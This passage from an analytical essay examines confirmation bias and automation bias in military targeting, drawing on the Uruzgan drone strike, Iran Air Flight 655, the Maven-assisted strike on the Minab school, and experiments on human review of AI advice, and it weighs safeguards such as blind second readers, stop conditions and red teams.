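The biased observer also grows more confident. If they treat each reading as odds of 7 to 3, then after three more readings for fighters than for civilians, they will think fighters are about 13 times as likely. This lead grows by an average of three for every ten signs, so after 20 more signs it would typically be about nine, and the observer would put the odds at roughly 2,000 to 1.

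These values of *t* and *q* are illustrative and were not measured from the Predator crew or any other crew. The results depend heavily on them, as the table shows for an observer who starts with a lead of three hostile signs.

| How often a sign points the right way (*t*) | Misreading rate above which watching does harm | Chance of never returning to even odds if *q* = 0.3 | The same chance if *q* = 0.5 |
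|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 75% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 11% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0% | 45% |

Poor pictures probably make each sign less reliable, which lowers the threshold, and also leave more room for misreading. The model treats all signs as equally strong, but a very clear sign can correct a false belief that would otherwise persist. The bright clothing that made the helicopter crew stop firing was much stronger evidence than another glimpse of a man standing by a truck.

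The starting point also matters. With *t* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.5, someone who begins with no opinion has about a 19 per cent chance of settling permanently on the wrong answer, compared with about 87 per cent for someone who begins with a hostile lead of three signs. The second figure includes people who return to even odds and then go wrong again. Gregory thinks that the Predator crew inherited their belief from people who had already made up their minds. Nobody can say how many signs the crew treated the JTAC's word as equal to, but in the model an inherited belief is hard to lose even when most of the later evidence contradicts it.

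Rabin and Schrag also show that a biased observer can believe the less likely explanation. Suppose an observer starts with a hostile hunch, then reads ten signs as hostile and five as civilian without changing their mind. By their own count, the 15 signs make fighters nearly 70 times as likely as civilians. If the convoy held fighters, only 30 per cent of signs would point to civilians, and the observer would misread half of those, so they would read 15 per cent of all signs as civilian. If it held civilians, they would read 35 per cent as civilian. Five out of 15 is 33 per cent, much closer to the second figure. A colleague who knew about the bias, and had nothing else to go on, would put the odds at almost 5 to 1 that the people were civilians.

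So a reading that goes against what an observer expects deserves more weight than one that agrees with it. With these numbers, one civilian reading from a suspicious observer should count as much as about three hostile ones. At 0719 the mission intelligence coordinator suggested that the group had given up its attack, and his colleagues did not follow up on the remark. It was more informative than another report of tactical movement, because the crew had expected an attack for two hours.

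There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied how people choose financial advisers and found that first impressions lasted because clients used unclear signals to reinforce them. Almost two-thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model of this kind. Choosing an adviser is very different from watching a convoy, so the finding supports the general mechanism but doesn't help estimate *q* for a drone crew.

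### Counting one fact several times

An observer who reads every sign correctly can still become too confident by counting the same sign more than once. An observer who starts from even odds and sees one sign that is right 70 per cent of the time should be 70 per cent confident. If the same sign reaches them by three routes and they treat each report as separate evidence, they will be 93 per cent confident.

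This mistake is easy to make when reports pass through a chain of radios and chat rooms. It could have happened at Uruzgan whenever the screeners agreed with a sighting that the crew had already announced.

Double counting makes misreading more dangerous because it gives the observer a larger hostile lead. In the example above, an observer with a hostile lead of one has a 46 per cent chance of never returning to even odds. If colleagues repeat that one sign until the observer counts it as three, the chance rises to 84 per cent.

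Uncertainty can also get lost as people pass reports on. Krebs cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the mistaken American intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and found that analysts had built new assessments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. The same thing happened in the log at Kandahar, where one possible weapon became dozens of people carrying weapons within a few minutes.

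A person working alone can double count too. If a blurred object looks as much like a spade as a rifle, someone who already thinks the man holding it is a fighter may reasonably guess that it is a rifle. But if they then count the rifle as new evidence that he is a fighter, they have used their belief twice, because the picture gave no evidence either way. This can happen even when nobody is eager to fire, and it may be one of the main ways honest observers misread signs.

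The same mistake can also make a crew too confident that people are civilians. Ten glimpses of men sitting in a pickup with no visible rifles should count for less than ten independent signs that they are civilians, because rifles on the floor would be out of view every time.

### When a strong belief is reasonable

People who hold on to a belief despite contrary evidence are not always biased. Suppose an observer has good grounds for odds of 9 to 1 that a convoy carries fighters, and then sees one sign that favours civilians by 7 to 3. The odds should fall to a little under 4 to 1, or 79 per cent, so the observer would be right to keep treating the convoy as probably hostile.

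A strong belief can also justify doubting a report. Someone who thinks they are watching fighters will expect rifles, not children, so they may fairly ask for better proof of a child than of a rifle. This weakens one of the more persuasive pieces of evidence against the Predator crew, who accepted a possible rifle much more readily than a possible child. That difference would not prove bias if the crew had good reasons for their initial belief.

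Sabourian and Sibert (2008) describe three situations in which rational people behave exactly as if they had confirmation bias, and use their model to explain some apparently irrational behaviour by bankers. If they are right, an outsider often can't identify the bias from stubbornness or error alone.

One way to tell rational updating from confirmation bias is to ask the observer, before the next look, how likely they are to see a rifle if the people are fighters and how likely if they are civilians. If an observer who is 75 per cent sure they are fighters answers 60 per cent and 30 per cent, seeing a rifle should raise their confidence to about 86 per cent, and seeing none should lower it to about 63 per cent. A rational observer's confidence may change only a little, but it has to fall if no rifle appears. An observer who stays at 75 per cent, or takes the missing rifle as proof of concealment,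 fails the test.

The test works because if one result would count in favour of a belief, the opposite result must count against it, so an observer cannot rationally expect to become more confident whatever they see. The observer has to answer before looking, because after seeing no rifles it is easy to think of a reason why fighters would have hidden them.

In a laboratory, researchers could also show the same independent signs to two groups in opposite orders. A rational observer would reach the same conclusion either way, because multiplying the odds from each sign gives the same result in any order. In Rabin and Schrag's model, the order matters because the early signs affect how the observer reads the later ones.

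Nobody gave the Predator crew such a test. A strong belief could excuse them for discounting any one piece of evidence, whether the missing rifles, the reports of children or the vehicles driving past roads back to Khod. Together, though, these should have lowered their confidence at least a little.

The objection also depends on the observer having good reason to start at 9 to 1 odds, which the JTAC did not have when he called the vehicles "bad". The strike cell in Kabul started with better evidence, so it was reasonable to keep following Ahmadi after one or two innocent-looking stops. By the afternoon, though, someone should have been able to say how an ordinary working day, seen from the air, would have differed from the one they were watching.

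## When a machine makes the first judgment

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people decided what the vehicles were before they had much evidence, and others then looked for signs that supported that judgment. Armed forces now also use software to nominate targets, so a reviewer's starting hypothesis may come from software instead of a colleague. In an earlier disaster, a machine recorded the facts correctly, but the people using it believed something else.

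### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar to track many aircraft at once. The Aegis tapes show the airliner climbing after take-off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Yet in the last minute before the ship fired, sailors told Captain Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

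The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. They also had little time. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire.

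The aircraft had a hostile label almost from the start. Guidance for US ships in the Gulf told crews to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Then the sailor in charge of identification picked up a single signal in a code that Iranian F-14s used. The equipment didn't follow a moving aircraft unless the operator adjusted it by hand, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Nobody received it again, and the ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's civilian code. But the aircraft was now in the ship's computer as an F-14, which made one sailor's inference look like an established fact. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, called the entry "a positive, authoritative identification".

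According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the aircraft in the published flight schedule. The sailor did not find it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule crossed a time zone and the airliner had left late. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

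The sailor kept reporting a descent, although his console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crist thought the most reasonable explanation was "scenario fulfillment", suggested by Navy medical experts, in which someone convinced that an attack is under way rejects data that don't fit. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at his own console. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

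The reported descent may have another explanation. *The Vincennes incident* examines whether the crew confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with another aircraft's. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet, which was descending over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers asked about the old number, so the answer he got was accurate for the Navy jet, not the airliner. If this is right, the computer contributed to the mistake about altitude, but the F-14 label came earlier and had a different cause.

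It is also unclear how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when it deserves trust. Their claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner goes too far, since Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It recorded the altitude and the civilian code, which people had to interpret.

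### How software proposes targets

The main American targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the United States used widely in the war against Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and generated attack options, such as which weapon to use. He was speaking at a Palantir conference, so his description is probably favourable.

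Speed is a large part of Maven's appeal. Against Iran, the software reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people using Maven in an Army corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, and recognising an object is only one part of choosing a target.

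Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. He insisted that humans approved the strikes, but a person who approves a strike after a glance at a list checks it far less thoroughly than one who first spends an hour on fresh analysis.

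### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

The mistake seems to have begun with an old record. Particle.news cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note saying it was a school. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it was unclear whether anyone had asked to have them compared with older images. Anyone who relied on the old record without that comparison had no obvious reason to question the military label.

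In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike on the Minab school probably reflected a common human error in wartime. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that gave AI some of the blame. Erfan's (2026) headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates this finding, because the article says the review also listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

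Human error and overreliance on AI could both have contributed. If people failed to update the database and Maven drew on it, the software would have passed their mistake on faster and made it look like a fresh assessment. A reviewer who then checked Maven's recommendation against the same database would have found a match, but only because both relied on the same outdated information.

There is still no public account of what the human check at Minab involved. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent. It remained unpublished in late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, we don't know how long that person looked, at which images, or whether they could have learned that the building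 was a school. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions and that this was not "a blameless mistake".

Accounts of Israeli practice in Gaza also differ on how carefully people checked the machine's output. The Israeli army used systems called Gospel and Lavender to generate recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender proposed. The army replied that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the early claim was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

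If commanders accept the software's target nominations at 80 per cent confidence, and the scores are accurate, up to one in five may be wrong before anyone reviews them. This would be a different problem from rushed review, because even a careful reviewer could find some of these mistakes only with information that the software had missed or misjudged.

### How automation bias and confirmation bias can join

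Automation bias affects how strongly a reviewer believes a machine's nomination before watching the video, and confirmation bias then affects what the reviewer sees in the video. Either bias can occur alone, but the two are worse together.

Suppose 60 per cent of a system's nominations are correct. A reviewer looks at one nominated person and sees a sign that favours "civilian" by 7 to 3. The table shows how confident the reviewer then is that the person is a fighter.

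| Weight given to the nomination | Reads the sign correctly | Misreads it as equally strong evidence of a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as 60% reliable, which it is | 39% | 78% |
| Treats it as 90% reliable | 79% | 95% |

Either error alone leaves the reviewer about twice as confident as they should be. With both, they become more certain that the person is a fighter after seeing evidence that the person is a civilian. More video may not help, because a belief that starts this strong can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence if the reviewer keeps misreading it.

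In Wood and Rebera's hypothetical case, the reviewer can stop a mistake only by treating the lack of a visible weapon as evidence against the software's flag. A reviewer who trusts the software might instead assume that the weapon was hidden, as the Predator crew did, or that the software had detected something a person can't see.

The software may also select what the reviewer sees. If it presents only the moments that led to the nomination, the reviewer will see a man carrying a long object but not the hour he spent digging with it. The search would then be biased even if the reviewer interpreted every image fairly.

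A more accurate system doesn't necessarily solve the problem of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People presumably stop checking when they rarely find anything wrong. Total mistakes could still fall because the system would make fewer wrong nominations, but the human check would add less than it seems to.

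### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers follow bad advice. In May 2025, they gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a task that members of the public had done in 2022. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, from nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In the main rounds they had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

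The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI's advice was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
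| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the other group. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the two groups were surveyed three years apart, with news about AI in between.

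The high rates in the third row probably overstate how often both groups reject good advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each. That gives about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 the researchers count. So they seem to have included nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the cadet already agreed and had no reason to switch.

The order of events also limits how far the experiment applies to nominations. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Someone reviewing a nomination sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent opinion. The cadets were reluctant to abandon their own first judgment, which was useful when the AI was wrong. The same tendency could make a reviewer reluctant to abandon a machine's nomination.

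### Researching an answer one has already seen

A second set of experiments comes closer to a nomination, though it has nothing to do with war. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people judging whether an AI's answers were right. In one, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each answer was. Then they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. They knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", but not that the actual figure was 75 per cent. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

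On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not that claim supported its conclusion. A reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming the software's claim that a man is carrying something and becoming more confident that he is a fighter.

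All this checking did not make people more accurate than the AI. They got about 74 per cent right, while a separate group of ten who did their own research without any AI answers averaged 73 per cent. Two of those ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, though ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better.

Bias may not fully explain the growing confidence. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the most easily found evidence may also have been misleading, which could have made even an unbiased person more confident in the wrong answer. Participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong, so their research was of some use.

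In the other study, 192 participants questioned an older model in a chat. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. Some participants caught the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. A better model would contradict itself less often, and a reviewer who sees only a number on a screen can't use this method at all.

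### Is a score harder to doubt than a colleague?

A machine's first judgment would probably be harder to question than a person's. A figure such as 87 per cent looks like a measurement, even if it rests on an old database entry. The Predator pilot could have asked the JTAC why he thought the vehicles were "bad", and would have learned that the JTAC had nothing tying the intercepts to them. Software may offer no reason that a reviewer can assess, and a reviewer with a long list of nominations has less time to ask for one.

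But a colleague can pressure a reviewer in ways that software can't. The JTAC was on the ground, expecting an attack, and the Predator crew wanted to protect him. On the *Vincennes*, an experienced officer believed shouted reports instead of the console in front of him because he trusted the people shouting. A reviewer might find it easier to reject a software score, since doing so doesn't seem to question anyone's judgment or put anyone in danger.

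In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with advice from a supposed human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The public showed no clear difference either. The AI label made little difference on this task, but cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the source was well tested. Real software would have a reputation, and officers might hear that it was well tested even if it was not.

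Software could also search for evidence against a strike. It could list the features a proposed target would have if it were a school and check for them, and a night of fear about an ambush would not affect its search. The Decoder describes a proposal for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, which would flag discrepancies for a person to examine. After Minab, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Such a review could have caught the mistake at Minab if the software had compared new satellite images with old ones, but not if it had used the same outdated record.

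Even a simple display might help. After Flight 655, Crowe recommended showing on the ship's large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. At Uruzgan, software could have shown how far the convoy was from Khod and whether it was moving away. But people would still have to notice the display, and Colonel Benton missed the direction icon that was already on the video.

The Uruzgan strike shows that trained observers can take over a suspicion from someone else and keep it for hours while the evidence changes. No machine nominated the convoy, so the case can't show how people respond when one does. It is reasonable to expect observers to hold on to a suspicion from software in the same way, and the work by Recchia and colleagues gives some support for this. But their participants answered written questions, and the West Point cadets looked at still pictures of aircraft. Neither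 experiment asked working analysts to watch video of people whom software had already labelled as fighters, so the size of the combined effect in a real last look before a strike is still unknown.

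## How to build a last check that can overturn a nomination

People asked only whether a nomination still seems right will usually say yes. A last check can overturn a nomination only if someone is likely to see something different and the strike can be stopped because of it.

The convoy's halt for repairs at Uruzgan is a good test of possible safeguards. Starting around 0730, the vehicles stood still in daylight for about half an hour, roughly 11 km from Khod. Nobody in them was shooting, and the strike did not come until 0846.

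### Putting observations and predictions in writing

The simplest safeguard is for observers to report what they see before they say what it means. An analyst might type "four men standing, one apart from the others, nothing visible in their hands", and then on a separate line, "possible lookout". The commander can then tell what the analyst saw from what the analyst inferred. This also matters legally, because commanders rely on analysts when they decide whether something is a lawful target and what precautions to take. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) describes this reliance as seldom discussed.

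This takes only seconds, and the commander still gets the analyst's expert opinion. But it can't correct an observer who mistakes a stick for a rifle. There seems to be no published trial of it with drone crews.

A crew can also write down who else the people might be and what the camera should show in that case. If the convoy held families on their way to the highway, it would keep going west past the roads to Khod, and there would be women and children in the closed vehicles. The Predator pilot briefly wondered whether these were locals trying to get away, but nobody worked out how to check.

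Experiments give some support for this. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. Students told to be as objective as possible still favoured the study that agreed with them. The bias largely disappeared among students told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. Since the general instruction did not help, there is reason to doubt that a lecture on confirmation bias would have changed much at Creech. The image analysts who had to list other causes for their data also did better, though they took longer.

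A prediction is more useful if the crew decides beforehand what it will do if the prediction fails. Suppose the JTAC and the pilot had agreed at 0708 that the vehicles would no longer count as an imminent threat if they drove past three more roads to Khod. Suppose also that fighters on a flanking move would drive past each road half the time, while travellers would drive past all of them. Fighters would then pass all three only one time in eight. After the third road, someone who had started at odds of 9 to 1 that these were fighters should think it barely more likely than not.

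Clinical trials have stopping rules for much the same reason, since researchers who hope for a result find it hard to decide fairly when to give up. The drawback for the military is rigidity, because fighters who learned the rule could take the long road or bring a child along to avoid a strike. The conditions would therefore have to stay secret, and meeting one should force a new decision without ruling out a strike for good.

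Holder argues that people at Uruzgan used the rules as a list of things to find. If so, others might treat a new form the same way. A stop condition is harder to misuse, because finding it counts against the strike, but an eager crew could still decide that a small child was an "adolescent", so someone other than the crew should judge whether the condition has been met.

### Trials of competing hypotheses

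The best-known structured method for intelligence analysts, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), has a disappointing record. It was devised by Heuer, whose book for the CIA described the trouble with early guesses. An analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

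In 2008 Lehner, Adelman and two colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on people investigating an explosion aboard the battleship *Iowa*. ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in participants with no professional experience of analysis. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH had no significant effect on the bias.

In 2018 David Mandel and two colleagues reported a trial in which 50 intelligence analysts judged which of four tribes a person belonged to. Those who had just learned ACH and used it were slightly less accurate than those who worked without it. A 2019 paper, apparently on the same experiment, found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias and some signs that it made judgments less consistent. The analysts using ACH had skipped some steps of the method.

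The analyst still decides what counts as consistent, which probably helps explain these results. Someone who believes the men have rifles under their clothes will mark "no rifles visible" as consistent with fighters, and the table then makes a biased reading look orderly. The image analysts had a narrower question to answer on their form, which may be why it did better, but that trial was too small to show that one kind of form works and the other doesn't.

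Simple arithmetic helped Mandel's analysts much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, so it would do much less for a group who had all heard the same opinion first.

### A second reader who has not heard the nomination

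Forensic scientists use a procedure called sequential unmasking to keep an examiner's judgment separate from the rest of a case. A DNA examiner records what a sample from the crime scene shows before seeing the suspect's profile. The examiner then receives further information in a set order, and the first record stays on file even if they later change their mind.

In 2011 Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian showed why the order might matter. They gave 17 DNA examiners a mixed sample from a rape case without telling them about the investigation. The original analysts, who knew about it, had said that a suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the sample inconclusive. Examiners often disagree about mixed samples anyway, so knowledge of the case may not explain the whole difference.

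Before a strike, a second reader would watch the video without knowing what the JTAC or the software had concluded. The reader would write an answer to "Who are these people and what are they doing?" rather than "Can you see weapons?" The reader would then learn about the intercepts, which are real evidence, and finally about the nomination.

Analysts who receive a clip from a strike cell can guess that someone suspects the people it shows. The military would therefore have to mix in routine footage, including some of people it knew to be civilians. This would take up analysts' time, but it would also show how often each analyst misses civilians or raises a false alarm.

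An invented example shows how much keeping the readers apart can reduce shared misses. Suppose each reader misses civilians 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss them in 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reader repeats 80 per cent of the first one's misses, perhaps because both heard the nomination, both will miss them in 16 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.8).

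The check will also stop some valid strikes. Suppose two readers work independently, either can abort, and each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of valid strikes. Together they will let through 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) and stop 19 per cent.

| Arrangement | Strikes on civilians that go ahead | Valid strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent readers, either can abort | 4% | 19% |
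| Two readers, the second repeating 80% of the first's misses and false alarms; either can abort | 16% | 12% |
| Two independent readers, both must object | 36% | 1% |

If both readers must object to stop a nomination, civilians are less safe with two readers than with one. This is roughly what happened to the screeners' report of children at Uruzgan.

Whether 19 per cent is too high depends on how often nominations are wrong. If 100 out of 1,000 nominations would hit civilians, adding an independent reader prevents another 16 of those strikes but also stops another 81 valid ones. If 400 would hit civilians, it prevents another 64 and stops another 54. A commander needs to know the error rate to judge this trade sensibly, and casualty records don't show it.

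The 4 per cent figure is also optimistic, because some pictures are hard for everyone. Suppose readers never miss civilians in half the cases but miss them 40 per cent of the time in the other half. Each reader still misses 20 per cent overall, but two readers who never speak to each other will both miss them in 8 per cent of all cases (half of 0.4 × 0.4). Keeping the nomination secret can't lower that rate, but a different camera angle might, as might letting the second reader ask the sensor operator to look somewhere else.

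### Getting an objection to the commander

A red team is a group whose job is to argue against a plan or an assumption. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) describes it as an independent "decision-support staff organization" that can act as devil's advocate. Because a red team only advises, a commander who is sure of a target can listen to its objections and go ahead anyway, as officers did after the aid official's warning in Mosul.

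People also tend to discount someone who is assigned to disagree. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a person playing devil's advocate did less to stimulate original thinking than one who really held the minority view. Some who heard the devil's advocate mainly thought of more arguments for what they already believed.

A red team would therefore be more useful if it could halt a strike for a limited time, say ten minutes, while the commander answered its objection. If the commander still wanted to attack, an officer outside the strike cell could decide, and both would record their reasons. Ten minutes could be too long for soldiers who need the strike. Red team members would know this and might rarely use a power that could make them responsible for a soldier's death.

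Analysts also need a direct line to whoever decides on the strike, which they lacked both at Uruzgan and in Helmand. But adding people to the conversation can delay help to men under fire, and a two-way line would let analysts hear the commander's fears and start to share them. One answer is a one-way channel on which analysts can send only a few kinds of message, such as "children present" or "moving away", and nobody can reword them on the way.

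### Stopping the vehicles instead

All these methods try to get more information from imagery that may not show whether the people in it are hostile. When time allows, troops can instead warn people off or make them stop, and see what they do.

Stopping a vehicle has its own dangers. A driver may not understand a warning shot, or may panic and speed up. In 2010 McChrystal told his troops that they had shot an amazing number of people at checkpoints and on the roads, and that to his knowledge none had turned out to be a threat. Fighters can hit helicopters that come close enough to inspect a vehicle. Stopping a vehicle makes most sense when it is far from both troops and crowds, as the convoy was. Officers who feared a car bomb in central Kabul had better reasons not to try it.

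### What could have changed the result at Uruzgan

| Safeguard | What it could have added during the halt | Chance of changing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing before interpreting | "23 people, sex unclear" instead of "no females" | Low by itself |
| Writing down the civilian hypothesis | A reason to look for families in and around the SUVs | Moderate |
| Stop conditions set beforehand | A formal end to the claim of imminent threat | High, if the captain had agreed to them |
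| Second reader without the nomination | A fresh count, and perhaps a doubt about the women | Uncertain, given the picture |
| Direct line from the screeners | Their reasons for thinking that the vehicles were leaving | Moderate |
| Red team able to halt a strike | The Kandahar lawyer's advice, but earlier | High |
| Stopping or warning the vehicles | A close look at the passengers, in colour | Highest |

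These judgments are about a single morning, and nobody can test them. The information safeguards rank lower because the captain had already fitted the vehicles' turn west into his theory of an encirclement, and he might have done the same with the screeners' reasons.

He could not have done that if someone else had ordered the halt. When the pilot relayed the count with two "possible children" at 0738, 68 minutes were left before the strike. Someone at Kandahar whose job was to object could have measured the distance and phoned a lawyer in a fraction of that time. Officers there did both within the hour, but nobody was responsible for preventing anyone from firing in the meantime.

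The two Kiowas, which had been supporting the team since about 0630, could also have taken a close look before the strike. A Kiowa crew finally stopped firing because of the colours of the women's clothing. A pass at a safe distance might have shown those colours an hour earlier, when people were standing around a broken-down vehicle in daylight. The pass would have given away the captain's plan to let the vehicles come to him, but by then they were no longer heading towards him.

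The crew was in no danger of losing the pickup during that half-hour, so the sensor operator could have spent several minutes examining each SUV with the colour camera. This would have required no new equipment or authority. The civilian hypothesis matters mainly because it gives people a reason to do this.

### Delay and the danger to troops

Many officers worry that checks like these will get soldiers killed. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) discusses the fear that the military would have to fight "with one hand tied behind its back", which is strongest for a war against a large army. The fear is reasonable. In the example of the two readers, some of the extra valid strikes they stopped would have been against people about to attack, and a target who drives away may not appear again.

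The checks can depend on how much time there is. When troops are exchanging fire, analysts might only describe what they see and warn of civilians or friendly soldiers. At Uruzgan the captain had been willing to wait since 0627, and in Kabul the cell followed Ahmadi for eight hours, so a second reading would have delayed neither strike if it had started early enough. The lighter check would have to be limited to actual exchanges of fire, because the captain's precautionary "AirTIC" became a report of a battle after only a few telephone calls.

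Mistaken strikes can also put troops in danger. They use up weapons and attention while the real attackers go free, and the mistaken strike in Helmand killed two Americans. Senior commanders made a similar argument when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked them in early 2025 about cutting the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme. According to ProPublica's reporting, carried in Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), leaders at Central Command wrote that cuts would make US operations less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

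Hegseth offered the option of abolishing the programme, but none of the 11 commanders in the poll chose it. Nine accepted a 65 per cent cut to keep it running, and two wanted to keep all of it. The Army's civilian leadership disagreed and called the programme redundant. The commanders gave no figures in the passages that ProPublica published, and some were defending their own staff. Still, they were responsible for the troops whom delay would endanger, so their support is fairly good evidence that the checks were tolerable in practice.

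The reply is weaker when there are too many nominations. If software proposed 1,000 targets a day and a second reader spent half an hour on each, the work would fill about 63 eight-hour shifts a day. A force without enough readers would have to attack fewer targets or check them less carefully.

### What the Pentagon required, and what remains

The Pentagon adopted several of these ideas after the Kabul strike, following the Air Force Inspector General's request for procedures against confirmation bias. One of the 11 objectives in its 2022 action plan was to reduce misidentification, partly by addressing cognitive biases such as confirmation bias.

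Regional commands had to set up red teams, train people about bias before they deployed, and publish a policy on positive identification covering sources and levels of certainty. The Army was to open a red team school. Eight commands would start with two red team staff each and would probably need four each eventually.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that applies across the armed forces, requires commands to have identification criteria and "efforts, such as red teaming" to make misidentification less likely. The passages on cognitive bias in the two documents do not give a red team the power to halt a strike, nor do they require a reviewer who has not heard the nomination.

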